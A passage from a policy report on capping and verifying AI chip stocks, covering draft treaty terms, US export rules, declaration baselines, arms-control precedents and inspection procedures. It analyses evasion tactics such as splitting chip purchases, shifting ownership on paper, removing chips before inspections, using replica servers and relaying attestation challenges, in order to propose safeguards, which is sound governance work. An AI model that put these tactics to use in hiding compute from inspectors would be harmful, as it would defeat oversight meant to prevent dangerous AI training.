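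The draft would also let the treaty's governing council cap annual production of AI chips at a level that allows owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. A country that left the treaty would then have no large reserve of new chips.

### American export rules

The US government came closest to limiting national chip stocks in January 2025, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Officials would judge each application by the destination, the quantity of computing power and the recipient's security. Allies could receive unlimited numbers of chips, most countries could receive a limited quantity, and countries such as China could receive none.

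A typical country in the limited group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. In H100s that is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900

The allocation worked as a three-year import quota, although it resembled a possession limit. Chips already in the country did not count towards it, and scrapping a chip did not make room for another. Small orders did not count either, so a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the country's allocation. Thirty such buyers could together have imported more in one year than the allocation allowed in three years.

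The rule limited trusted cloud companies differently, by where they put their computing power. A company could place at most 25% of it outside the United States and its close allies, and at most 7% in any one country in the limited group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home. These were limits on stock, but they were set as percentages of the company's total, so the amount allowed in a country changed when the total did. A company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents could have 70,000 in one such country. If it then scrapped 100,000 at home, the same 70,000 would be 7.8% of its total and would breach the limit.

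A percentage limit also changes the incentive to cheat. A holder under a fixed limit gains by declaring too few chips, but under a percentage limit it can also gain by declaring too many at home, since every 100 nonexistent chips declared there allow seven real ones abroad. Inspectors would have to check that declared chips exist as well as look for hidden ones.

Nobody ever had to comply with these limits. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a legal news article, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule formally remained until November 2026, when a new export rule removed it, including the exception for small orders and the scheme for trusted data centres. Morrison Foerster adds that a few provisions remain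 in force, including an exception for chip manufacturing.

The rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, limits the ratio between two flows. To qualify for the more lenient licence review, an exporter must certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 1.2 million units of a chip, China and Macau can receive up to 600,000. If American sales rise to 1.6 million, the maximum rises to 800,000. The maximum stops rising when American customers stop buying the product, but it does not fall when they scrap units they already have.

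Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under one million Nvidia H200 chips. They put that at more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The 50% cap does not limit what any one buyer may have, so a single company could in principle buy most of the H200s. The figures also depend on the exporter's own sales data. Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm the chips' performance, but it does not audit the total.

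The Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft of another worldwide rule in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. An official told reporters that all the discussions had been preliminary. Eastland (2026) writes in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that approval would have depended partly on how much computing power each end user wanted.

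Press accounts of the draft describe several levels. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, the lowest level covered shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would have received quick approval. Medium-sized buyers would have had to disclose their activities and let American officials inspect their sites. A single organisation with 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would probably have needed talks between governments, and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. CNA reports that buyers of up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their own government.

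The top level depended on what an organisation had in a country, so officials would have needed to know its stock there. But a buyer who accepted the terms could have gone above 200,000, so the level would not have been a possession limit.

The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s, which is 47 times MIRI's limit. It counts only the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from China and other restricted countries, so a data centre with a million chips and no such customers is unaffected. As of December 2026, the United States has no general cap on the number of AI chips an approved holder may have.

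### Which chips count towards whose limit

Suppose 10,000 people each buy 16 H100s, for about $5 billion in total. None of them would need a declared facility under MIRI's draft, but together they would have 160,000 chips. If those chips could work together perfectly at 40% of peak speed, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in under five hours. Over ordinary internet connections they would be far slower, because they would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

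The draft treaty covers this kind of cooperation. If owners network their chips to work together, the treaty counts those chips as one group, however far apart they are. It also forbids splitting up a large cluster or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But cooperation would be hard to prove, because an inspector who visited one of the 10,000 owners would find 16 chips whether or not that owner was part of a larger project. Governments would also have to look at sales records and network traffic.

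MIRI does not propose to register every small sale. One reason, according to the treaty notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is that few loose chips should remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the large clusters. That seems plausible early on, but the limit would later give anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring a reason to buy chips sixteen at a time.

Cloud regulators have a similar problem with customers who spread their work over many small rentals. Some of the experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. In general:

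threshold per site = chips needed for the forbidden run ÷ number of sites that could share it

For the year-long run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs about 8,000 H100s, the threshold would have to be 800 chips if ten sites could share the work, and 16 if 500 sites could. Low thresholds bring many more lawful users under scrutiny, and some of the experts worried that cloud providers would have to compare customers' behaviour across accounts. Others in the group expected well-chosen thresholds to affect only large and expensive clusters. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by capping the national total as well. A chip agreement could do the same, but the government would then need at least an estimate of how many chips its small holders have.

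A company can also divide its chips among subsidiaries, so a limit per holder needs a rule for corporate groups. The US Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own, and its ownership test could be adapted for chip limits. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the rule covers a firm if blacklisted companies own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The Commerce Department suspended the rule in November 2025 and scheduled its return for 10 November 2026.

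Suppose a company with a limit of 50,000 chips has 40,000 of its own and owns half of a joint venture with 20,000. Under a 50% ownership test, all the joint venture's chips count, and the company is 10,000 over. If it sells a tiny part of its share, it falls below 50% and none of them count. Testing for control as well as ownership would make it harder to avoid the limit this way. Holland & Knight reads a note in the November 2026 rule as requiring exporters to consider both. If two companies each own half of the joint venture, both must count the same 20,000 chips. This is reasonable for checking each company's limit, but a regulator who added the two companies' totals would overstate the national stock by 20,000.

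Leased and hosted chips may be owned by one company and in the custody of another, so a possession limit must specify which company counts as the holder. An advisory on Mondaq warns data-centre operators that US export rules may apply to them even if they only house their tenants' servers, and advises them to find out who owns and uses the chips in their buildings. Suppose a building has 100 unrelated tenants, each with 16 H100s. Under a limit based on ownership, nobody is in breach. If the operator has custody of all the servers, it counts as one holder with 1,600 chips under a limit based on custody. The total is the same under MIRI's draft, because the chips are in one place. Ownership is the easiest of the three bases to manipulate, since a sale on paper can move a server from one company's limit to another's without moving the machine.

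Chips in storage should count too, because their owner could install them within weeks. MIRI's definition includes any set of chips in one place, running or not, so a distributor with 24 boxed H100s in a warehouse would need to declare the warehouse. This would burden ordinary trade, but a limit that ignored boxed chips would allow a stockpile of any size next to an empty data centre.

A limit on the number of chips can weaken as new models come out. A provider limited to 50,000 chips could replace its H100s with newer chips of 40,000 TPP each and have about two and a half times the computing power without exceeding the limit. A limit of 790 million TPP would instead allow about 49,900 H100s or 19,750 of the newer chips. Under MIRI's draft, the provider could keep only six of the newer chips outside a declared facility, so one eight-chip server would exceed the limit.

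Because TPP leaves out memory, the January 2026 rule on China sets two ceilings for each chip, a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. A possession limit might need a similar second measure.

### Proving that a stock is below the limit

A provider may be willing to prove that it is obeying a limit without revealing how many chips it has. Competitors could learn from the exact number how fast the provider is growing, and a rival government could learn how much computing power the country could use for military work. If the limit is 50,000 chips, proof of compliance shows only that the provider has between zero and 50,000.

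The provider could let an inspector count the chips on condition that the inspector report only whether the total was within the limit. It could also use a cryptographic method called a range proof. It would publish its total in a scrambled form that it could not later change, with a mathematical proof that the hidden total was no more than 50,000. The proof covers only the number the provider entered, so somebody would still have to check that number against the chips in the building.

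Physical capacity offers another kind of proof, as the size of the reaction vessels does at a chemical facility. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so a data centre with a 7-megawatt supply cannot run more than 10,000 of them at full power. Inspectors could check the supply without entering the halls. However, this check would not detect chips in storage, and inspectors would need to recalculate the figure for chip models that do more work per watt.

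All these methods have difficulty verifying upper limits. A provider can prove that it has at least 30,000 chips by showing them to an inspector. To prove that it has at most 50,000, it has to show that it has no others elsewhere, which a count at a declared site cannot do.

The regulator also cannot detect theft or diversion from the limit alone. If 2,400 of the provider's 30,000 chips disappear, its stock falls to 27,600, which is further below the limit. The regulator would find the provider within the limit in both years, and would notice the loss only by comparing the exact book inventory with the exact physical count.

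The distance between the stock and the limit is the *headroom*:

headroom = limit − physical inventory

The provider's headroom is 20,000 chips. Some of this has an innocent use, since a provider replacing old servers may need both sets in the building for a few weeks. But a regulator who receives only yes-or-no answers cannot tell whether the headroom is still unused, because the provider could buy 20,000 more chips between two inspections and get the same answer at both. That many H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. With 25 such providers, the regulator would know only that the total was between zero and 1.25 million, when the true figure was 750,000.

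The regulator could reduce the headroom by setting each limit close to the holder's actual stock. With a margin of 5%, the provider's limit would be 31,500 instead of 50,000, and the provider could add only 1,500 chips without asking for an increase. But then anyone who knew the limit and the margin could work out the stock. A holder that wants to hide its stock from rivals would also have to hide its limit, while disclosing both to the inspectors.

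## What an opening baseline must establish

Every later balance starts from the opening stock, so a mistake there can stay in the account for years, depending on the kind of mistake. For example, a provider might declare 50,000 H100s on 1 January, with 40,000 at one site and 10,000 at another. If the first site has only 39,700, the first careful count will show the error and the provider can correct its list. But if the provider also omitted 2,000 chips held in a rented building, no count at the two declared sites will find them. The balances will show no discrepancy, because those chips are missing from both the opening stock and the later counts.

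The IAEA distinguishes these two failures. A declaration is *correct* if everything listed is as stated, and *complete* if nothing that should be listed is missing. The 300 absent chips make the provider's declaration incorrect, and the rented building makes it incomplete. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but they need evidence from elsewhere to test completeness.

A provider can also cheat by declaring too many chips. If it lists 1,000 chips that do not exist and nobody checks, it can later buy 1,000 smuggled chips and present them as part of its original stock. Inspectors therefore have to confirm at the start that the declared chips exist, even if their main worry is hidden ones.

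### What a holder would declare

Holders need to know which processors count as AI chips before they can list them. Al Ramiah and colleagues make this definition the first step in building a registry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, and says the term may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for it. Any definition will need revision. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. When a regulator widens the definition, holders will have to add chips they have owned for years. The account should show these as reclassified stock, because recording them as receipts with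 no matching shipper would look like smuggling.

A full declaration would have a line for each chip, with totals for each site:

| Entry | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | H100 with 80 GB of memory | The holder passes off old chips as new ones |
| Identifier | The manufacturer's number for that chip | The holder shows the same chip at two sites |
| Quantity | 40,000 at this site | Inspectors have no total to check |
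| Site | Building, hall and rack | Inspectors cannot find a particular chip |
| Owner | A bank that leases out servers | A sale on paper hides who controls the stock |
| Custodian | The cloud provider that runs them | Owner and operator each leave the chip to the other |
| Operating status | Running, boxed or broken | The holder omits chips because they are not in use |
| Cut-off date | Midnight UTC on 31 December | Holders count on different days |

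The draft treaty's register would contain fewer details. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each government would report the location, type, quantity and identifiers of the chips in its large clusters, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would not have to report the owner or the custodian. It would also have to give identifiers only "where available", so a holder could remove the labels from some chips and declare only their number. Inspectors would then have to attach their own labels on the first visit.

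Baker sketches a similar agreement that would also require governments to declare the machines that manufacture the chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy chips, or in transit for a limited time. Under a rule like this, a chip in any other kind of place is a violation, whatever its purpose there.

A chip's operating status is easy to check, but it can also change easily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that AI chips need server racks, cooling and networking, so a pile of chips on a table is plainly not running. Recording this status helps in planning inspections, but chips that are not running should still be declared, and chips in storage should still count toward a possession limit.

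### Why every holder needs the same date

If holders count on different days, chips that move between them can be counted twice or not at all, even when every holder reports truthfully. Suppose provider A counts its stock on 1 January and ships 3,000 chips to provider B on 10 January, and B counts on 31 January. Both declare the same 3,000 chips, so the national total is too high. If B counts on 1 January and A on 31 January, neither declares them.

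A common cut-off date fixes this if there is also a rule for chips in transit. The simplest rule is that the sender declares them until the recipient signs for them. A holder with 100,000 chips can count them over two weeks, then use its delivery and shipping records to work back to the number it held on the cut-off date.

The draft treaty sets a deadline for the first register but no common date for the figures in it, so two governments could submit registers on the same day with figures from different months.

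The date also affects what a holder can hide. If governments announce a cut-off six months ahead, a holder has six months to sell chips to a friendly company abroad. If they announce a date that has already passed, the holder can't change what it held on that date, although it can still backdate a sale. Asking for a list of every chip that left in the previous two years would make both tactics riskier.

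### The INF baseline of 1988

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, had one of the most thorough opening baselines in arms control. It required both countries to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between about 300 and 3,400 miles. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (Federation of American Scientists copy) lists both sides' stocks as of 1 November 1987. The United States had 689 intermediate-range missiles, the longer-range of the treaty's two classes, and the Soviet Union had 826.

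The two governments then had time to fix mistakes. On 21 May 1988 they exchanged corrected site coordinates, quantities and missile dimensions, according to a chronology hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. On 1 June, the day the treaty took effect, they exchanged a full update. A history of the American inspection agency, also on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, gives the totals for both classes of missile and their equipment:

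| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers | 289 | 825 |
| All declared items | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Sites | 31 | 130 |

Baseline inspections ran from 1 July to 29 August to confirm or correct the declared data. American teams had to be ready to visit two or three sites a week for eight weeks. They carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. According to a later part of the same history, on the Federation of American Scientists website, the inspectors recorded 7,681 items. The two declarations total 7,771, which is 90 (1.2%) more. Part of the difference may come from the missile plant at Votkinsk, the one Soviet site that had no baseline inspection, where American monitors took up permanent posts instead. The Soviet Union had also begun destroying missiles before the baseline period ended.

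Inspectors checked the technical data separately. One American team went to six Soviet sites, picked a missile, a launcher and a piece of equipment at random from each missile group, and measured them without relying on the declared figures. Those measurements became the standard for all later American inspections. A chip baseline would need similar measurements, because an inspector cannot tell from a label whether a chip performs as declared. Testing a few chips of each model would give reference figures for the rest.

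The INF baseline did well as a test of correctness but was incomplete, missing dozens of missiles. *The SS-23 Issue* (Hyde 1990), a statement by an American congressman, recounts that the Soviet Union declared in October 1989 that it had destroyed all its SS-23s, a missile type that the treaty banned. In March 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some of its own SS-23s. American officials asked about them and learned that Moscow had also transferred SS-23s to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria.

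East Germany had 24 SS-23 missiles. Later that month, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that if a group of missiles in Czechoslovakia were also SS-23s, the total would be 96, or about 30% of known Soviet production. The missiles became known because an ally mentioned them, not because an inspector found them.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), the Soviet Union denied breaking the treaty, arguing that it had handed over the missiles before signing and that the three recipients were not parties. The United States accused Moscow of bad faith because it was supposed to declare and destroy every SS-23. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the transfers might well have been legal, because the treaty covered only American and Soviet weapons. It also noted that Soviet negotiators had insisted on eliminating American-made missiles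 that West Germany had bought.

So the declaration may have been complete under the treaty's wording and still have left out almost a third of the missiles of a banned type. If a chip declaration counted only what each company owned, a company could use the same trick by transferring chips to a foreign subsidiary or a leasing firm. Asking for both owner and custodian would make this harder, and the list of recent departures would show where the chips went.

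### North Korea, South Africa, Iraq and Syria

In its initial report to the IAEA in May 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Samples that inspectors took from the plant indicated operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Inspectors could date the operations because plutonium-241 turns into another element, americium-241, at about 5% a year. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea had presented as coming from the same operation.

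The declaration was therefore incorrect about the plant's history and almost certainly incomplete about its output, but the samples could not show whether grams or kilograms were missing. Satellite images suggested that two undeclared waste stores held the evidence needed to settle this. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

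South Africa joined that treaty in July 1991 and submitted its initial report in October. The report listed highly enriched uranium but did not explain what it had been for. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining. The treaty required a statement of current stock, so leaving out the weapons did not in itself make the report incomplete. But the omission made inspectors want to know whether all the uranium was accounted for.

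To check South Africa's declaration, IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to calculate how much enriched uranium it could have made. All the uranium-235 that enters such a plant must leave in the product or the waste, so any shortfall might be hidden material. The method is sensitive to small errors. A plant that processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium takes in about 710 kilograms of uranium-235. If inspectors misjudge the share left in the waste by only 0.01 percentage points, their estimate of the uranium-235 in the product is wrong by about 10 kilograms. Early calculations for South Africa showed an apparent gap, but after studying the records the IAEA concluded that the figures were consistent and found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. The check depended on the government opening its records and letting inspectors visit sites it had not declared.

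Until 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material where Iraq said it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far broader powers than usual. In June 1991, acting on an intelligence tip, they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, and in July Iraq admitted to having an enrichment programme. Iraq's declaration had been incomplete, and counting the declared fuel more carefully would not have revealed this.

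Baker found the same pattern in his review of the nuclear record. No state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. But the IAEA had investigated undeclared facilities in four countries: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. In all but Iraq, where the wartime powers made the case unusual, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. The lack of diversions may show that inspections deter cheating at declared sites, but it also means that states serious about cheating used undeclared ones.

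The dispute over Syria's chemical weapons declaration has run the longest of the four. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had taken the declared stock out of the country by June 2014. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then found traces of agents at places where Syria had declared none. In response, Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by 2021. In 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible.

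Some of the amendments corrected details, but the main failure was that the declaration was incomplete, as sampling, interviews and the later attacks revealed. The government that made it fell in December 2024, and in 2025 the new authorities let OPCW teams visit suspected sites. By then the OPCW had information about more than 100 possible locations beyond those Syria had declared. Twelve years after the first declaration, the OPCW still could not confirm that it was accurate and complete.

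### What chips have instead of isotopes

The North Korean test does not work for chips. Baker notes that enriching uranium scatters tell-tale particles that inspectors can collect at some distance, and that AI has no obvious equivalent. A chip's label may show its manufacturing date, but nothing in the silicon shows where the chip has been since.

Chips are better documented than plutonium because very few companies make them and each chip has its own serial number. The IAEA knew that some of North Korea's plutonium was unaccounted for, but not how much. If a manufacturer's records show that 1,000,000 chips entered a country and their holders can account for only 950,000, inspectors have a list of 50,000 serial numbers to look for. Finding one of those chips in an unlisted building would prove that the declaration was incomplete. This works only if the manufacturer has kept honest records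 and the chips have not changed hands too often. These conditions are least likely to hold in a country that makes its own chips.

For AI chips, the rough equivalent of the South African approach would be to check purchase invoices and data-centre logs. These records are easier to work with than uranium measurements because an invoice for 10,000 chips has no margin of error. But inspectors would again depend on the holder's willingness to open its files.

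A baseline is harder to establish for chips than for missiles because chips are smaller and more numerous. The INF inspectors recorded fewer than 8,000 missiles and pieces of missile equipment in two months. One cloud provider can have 100,000 chips, and a few hundred fit in an ordinary room. Inspectors could not visit every place that might contain them, so a chip baseline would be weaker than the INF baseline for small stocks.

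It would also be harder to infer guilt from an omission. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a group of GPUs that can train medical models as well as cyberweapons. Undeclared sarin is strong evidence of bad intent, but forty undeclared GPUs may belong to a university department that did not read the rules. Regulators should expect many honest omissions in the first declarations and need a way to accept corrections without treating each one as an admission of guilt. However, a holder can abuse corrections by admitting only what inspectors have already found, as Syria's case shows. One safeguard is to require every amendment to state when the holder got the chips, from whom, and where it had kept them. A holder that amends its list repeatedly would then have to keep every account consistent with the sellers' records.

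### Starting without a full baseline

A government could avoid most of these problems by registering only chips made after a certain date. Factories would record each chip's number before shipping it, and nobody would have to search for old servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement that would begin this way, with unique numbers and a registry for the most advanced chips. Suppliers would then record who had custody of each chip. Later stages would require security features in the chips and deny the newest chips to countries that stayed out, which would give holders who wanted the next generation a reason to join.

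The old stock would shrink faster as a share of the total than in absolute terms. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 unregistered H100-equivalents and retires 200,000 of them a year. It adds new, registered chips worth 500,000 in the first year, 750,000 in the second and 1,125,000 in the third. After three years, 400,000 of its 2,775,000 H100-equivalents are unregistered, or about 14%. Those 400,000 are still 50 times as many as someone would need to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. The retirements may also slow down, because anyone who wanted to avoid oversight would pay extra for old chips and run them for longer.

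*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses this problem for a scheme that would build usage controls into new chips. It proposes a census of older data-centre chips, based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registries, then a recall of some to add the controls. The paper favours a low threshold for registration because a registry costs little to run and makes it easier to extend oversight later if older chips prove more dangerous than expected. It predicts that the remaining unregistered computing power will be roughly comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. This is optimistic if a country's government wants to keep a secret reserve.

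Starting with the largest holders is another way to proceed. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a timetable by cluster size, and its deadlines closely match the time each cluster would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations on the draft's fast 8-bit assumptions:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
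|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The match is sensible because it starts with the clusters that could break the training limit soonest, and it covers most of the chips quickly. If a country had 20 holders with 100,000 chips each, 200 with 2,000 each and 5,000 with 50 each, the total would be 2,650,000. Registering the 20 largest holders would cover 75% of the chips, and adding the next 200 would bring the figure to 91%. The remaining 5,000 holders would take most of the effort to register but hold only 9%.

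The timetable conflicts with the treaty's main text, which requires governments to find and register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. The longer period looks more realistic for small clusters, but it gives their holders up to two years to sell or hide the chips. MIRI acknowledges that registering clusters in stages creates more opportunities to set up secret data centres. To limit this, governments and inspectors would send staff to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone taking chips out, but smaller clusters, such as one with 900 chips, would be left unguarded.

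Under the draft's timetable, governments would also begin monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty took effect. Baker's history offers some support for a gradual start, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's system, for example, began with research reactors and expanded to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

Neither approach deals with holders who missed a deadline, by accident or on purpose. A government could offer them an amnesty, a period in which anyone may declare chips late without punishment. MIRI does not propose one, but its compensation schemes would serve some of the same purpose. Governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with subsidised electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100,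 buying all 250,000 chips from the small holders in the example would cost nearly $8 billion, so governments would probably have to rely mainly on subsidised hosting.

An amnesty appeals to a holder only if hiding is risky:

declare if chance of discovery × penalty > cost of declaring

Suppose a company has 1,000 undeclared H100s when a government offers an amnesty. Declaring them would mean moving them to a monitored site for $2 million, while discovery would cost the company $50 million in fines and lost chips. It should declare them if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 4%. If it expects another amnesty next year, it may decide to wait, because it only has to consider the risk of discovery until then. The government should therefore offer one amnesty with a fixed end and be visibly ready to search when it closes. Even a generous offer would do little to tempt a state with a secret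 AI project, because declaring the chips would mean giving up the project.

If the company declares its 1,000 chips late and records them as new receipts, the accounts will show a delivery with no matching shipment. The regulator should instead raise the opening stock by 1,000, note the date of the change and check the numbers against old sales records. Without that check, a holder could use the amnesty to declare chips it had smuggled the week before.

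The INF Treaty had a short period of this kind, though only for governments. The two sides exchanged their corrections in May 1988, and the first inspectors did not arrive until July.

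## Checking declared chips on site

Once a provider has declared its chips, inspectors can compare the list with what is in the building. American export officials already visit some data centres abroad to check particular shipments, but the procedure for checking a provider's whole stock comes mostly from proposals and nuclear inspections.

Suppose a provider has declared 100,000 chips in one large data centre. Its staff count all of them once a year, and inspectors test a sample. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a step-by-step guide to an inspection visit. Before the visit, the provider sends its inventory list with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Even without an inventory list, a visit can expose a large diversion if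 the building is plainly too small for the chips that should be there.

### From the list to the rack

When inspectors arrive, they first freeze movements, so that no chip enters or leaves until they have finished. Baker describes how inspectors under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, could patrol a site's perimeter, stand at the exits and examine departing vehicles. A freeze of a few days would delay few repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, or about nine a week. New deliveries can wait under seal in the loading bay.

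A freeze doesn't affect chips removed before the inspectors arrive, so short notice matters. States that accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's inspection rights, can have to admit inspectors to a declared nuclear site at two hours' notice, down from the earlier standard of 24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. If the provider learned of the visit when the inspectors landed, ten crews that each took out one eight-chip server every half hour could remove 240 servers, or 1,920 chips, in 12 hours.

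The provider then confirms its list as of that hour and cannot change it afterwards. The inspectors draw the sample only after this step, because a sample is much easier to fake than a whole stock. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 listed chips are gone and the inspectors ask to see 299. On average, the sample will include only about three missing chips. A provider that learned the selection a day early could bring those three back and pass.

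Neither side should control which chips are selected for inspection. An inspector with a free choice might pick the racks of a customer whose work interested his government, and a provider that could predict the choice would prepare for it. One solution is for both sides to write down secret numbers, reveal them at the same time, and use the sum to seed a random-number generator that makes the selection.

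Technicians use the rack map to lead the inspectors to each selected chip. Some chips will be elsewhere, perhaps because a server is being repaired, so the provider should have a fixed time, such as two hours, to produce them. A harder case is a provider that claims it shipped the chip the day before. To deal with this, Baker proposes a minimum holding period between receiving a chip and shipping it out. The IAEA's "mailbox declarations" work similarly. An operator reports nuclear material as it arrives, in a form the operator cannot alter later, and keeps the material on site long enough for an unannounced inspector to find it. If chips had to stay for 30 days, and inspectors came once at a random time in every 90 days, they would have a one-in-three chance of arriving while a given delivery still had to be there.

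### Reading a chip's identity

Inspectors have to establish that the chip in the rack is the one on the list. Possible identifiers differ in how easily a holder can fake them and in how much checking them disrupts a running data centre.

| Identifier | How inspectors read it | Effect on a running data centre | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | By eye or camera | None for the server's outer label, but chip labels are inside | Anyone can print a sticker |
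| Serial number reported by software | The provider runs a query | Almost none | The provider controls the software |
| Cryptographic key | The chip signs a random number | The chip must be on, and briefly answers the inspectors | A stolen key lets another device pose as the chip |
| Number fused into the die | An adapter on the circuit board's test pins | The server probably has to come out of service | Useful only with a reliable production record |
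| Manufacturing fingerprint | A test program on the chip | The chip stops other work during the test | Readings vary, and inspectors need an earlier one |

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men set up non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the people they meet against credentials received in advance, examine the stickers for tampering, and test whether the equipment works.

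A working chip can give better evidence. Some AI chips, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number unique to that chip. The inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's records. This exchange is called *attestation*, and remote location checks work by timing it over a network. A replica without a key cannot produce a valid signature, and an old signature cannot be reused because the random number is new each time. The provider might still relay the random number to the real chip in another country, so the inspectors should disconnect the server from the network and plug in their own computer.

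*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* casts doubt on whether the keys in existing chips are safe from the most capable governments. It is unclear how well Nvidia has protected the H100's key, and the chips do not appear to have had extremely rigorous testing. Attestation is probably good enough for enforcing export controls against an ordinary smuggler, but rival states checking each other's chips would need to support it with other identifiers.

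One of these is the electronic chip ID, a number that the factory burns into the die with fuses before packaging. A blog post by nacicankaya, *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that the number typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it with a standard adapter on four or five test pins, without opening the chip's package. Each fuse can change only once, from intact to blown, so a forger can spoil the number but cannot write any number he likes. To do that, he would have to remove the package, rework the circuit with an ion beam and reseal the chip, and a laboratory could look for traces of this. The author has not confirmed that TSMC uses this standard, but would be surprised if it had no equivalent. The check also depends on the factory's records being reliable, and TSMC could protect them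 by publishing a cryptographic summary.

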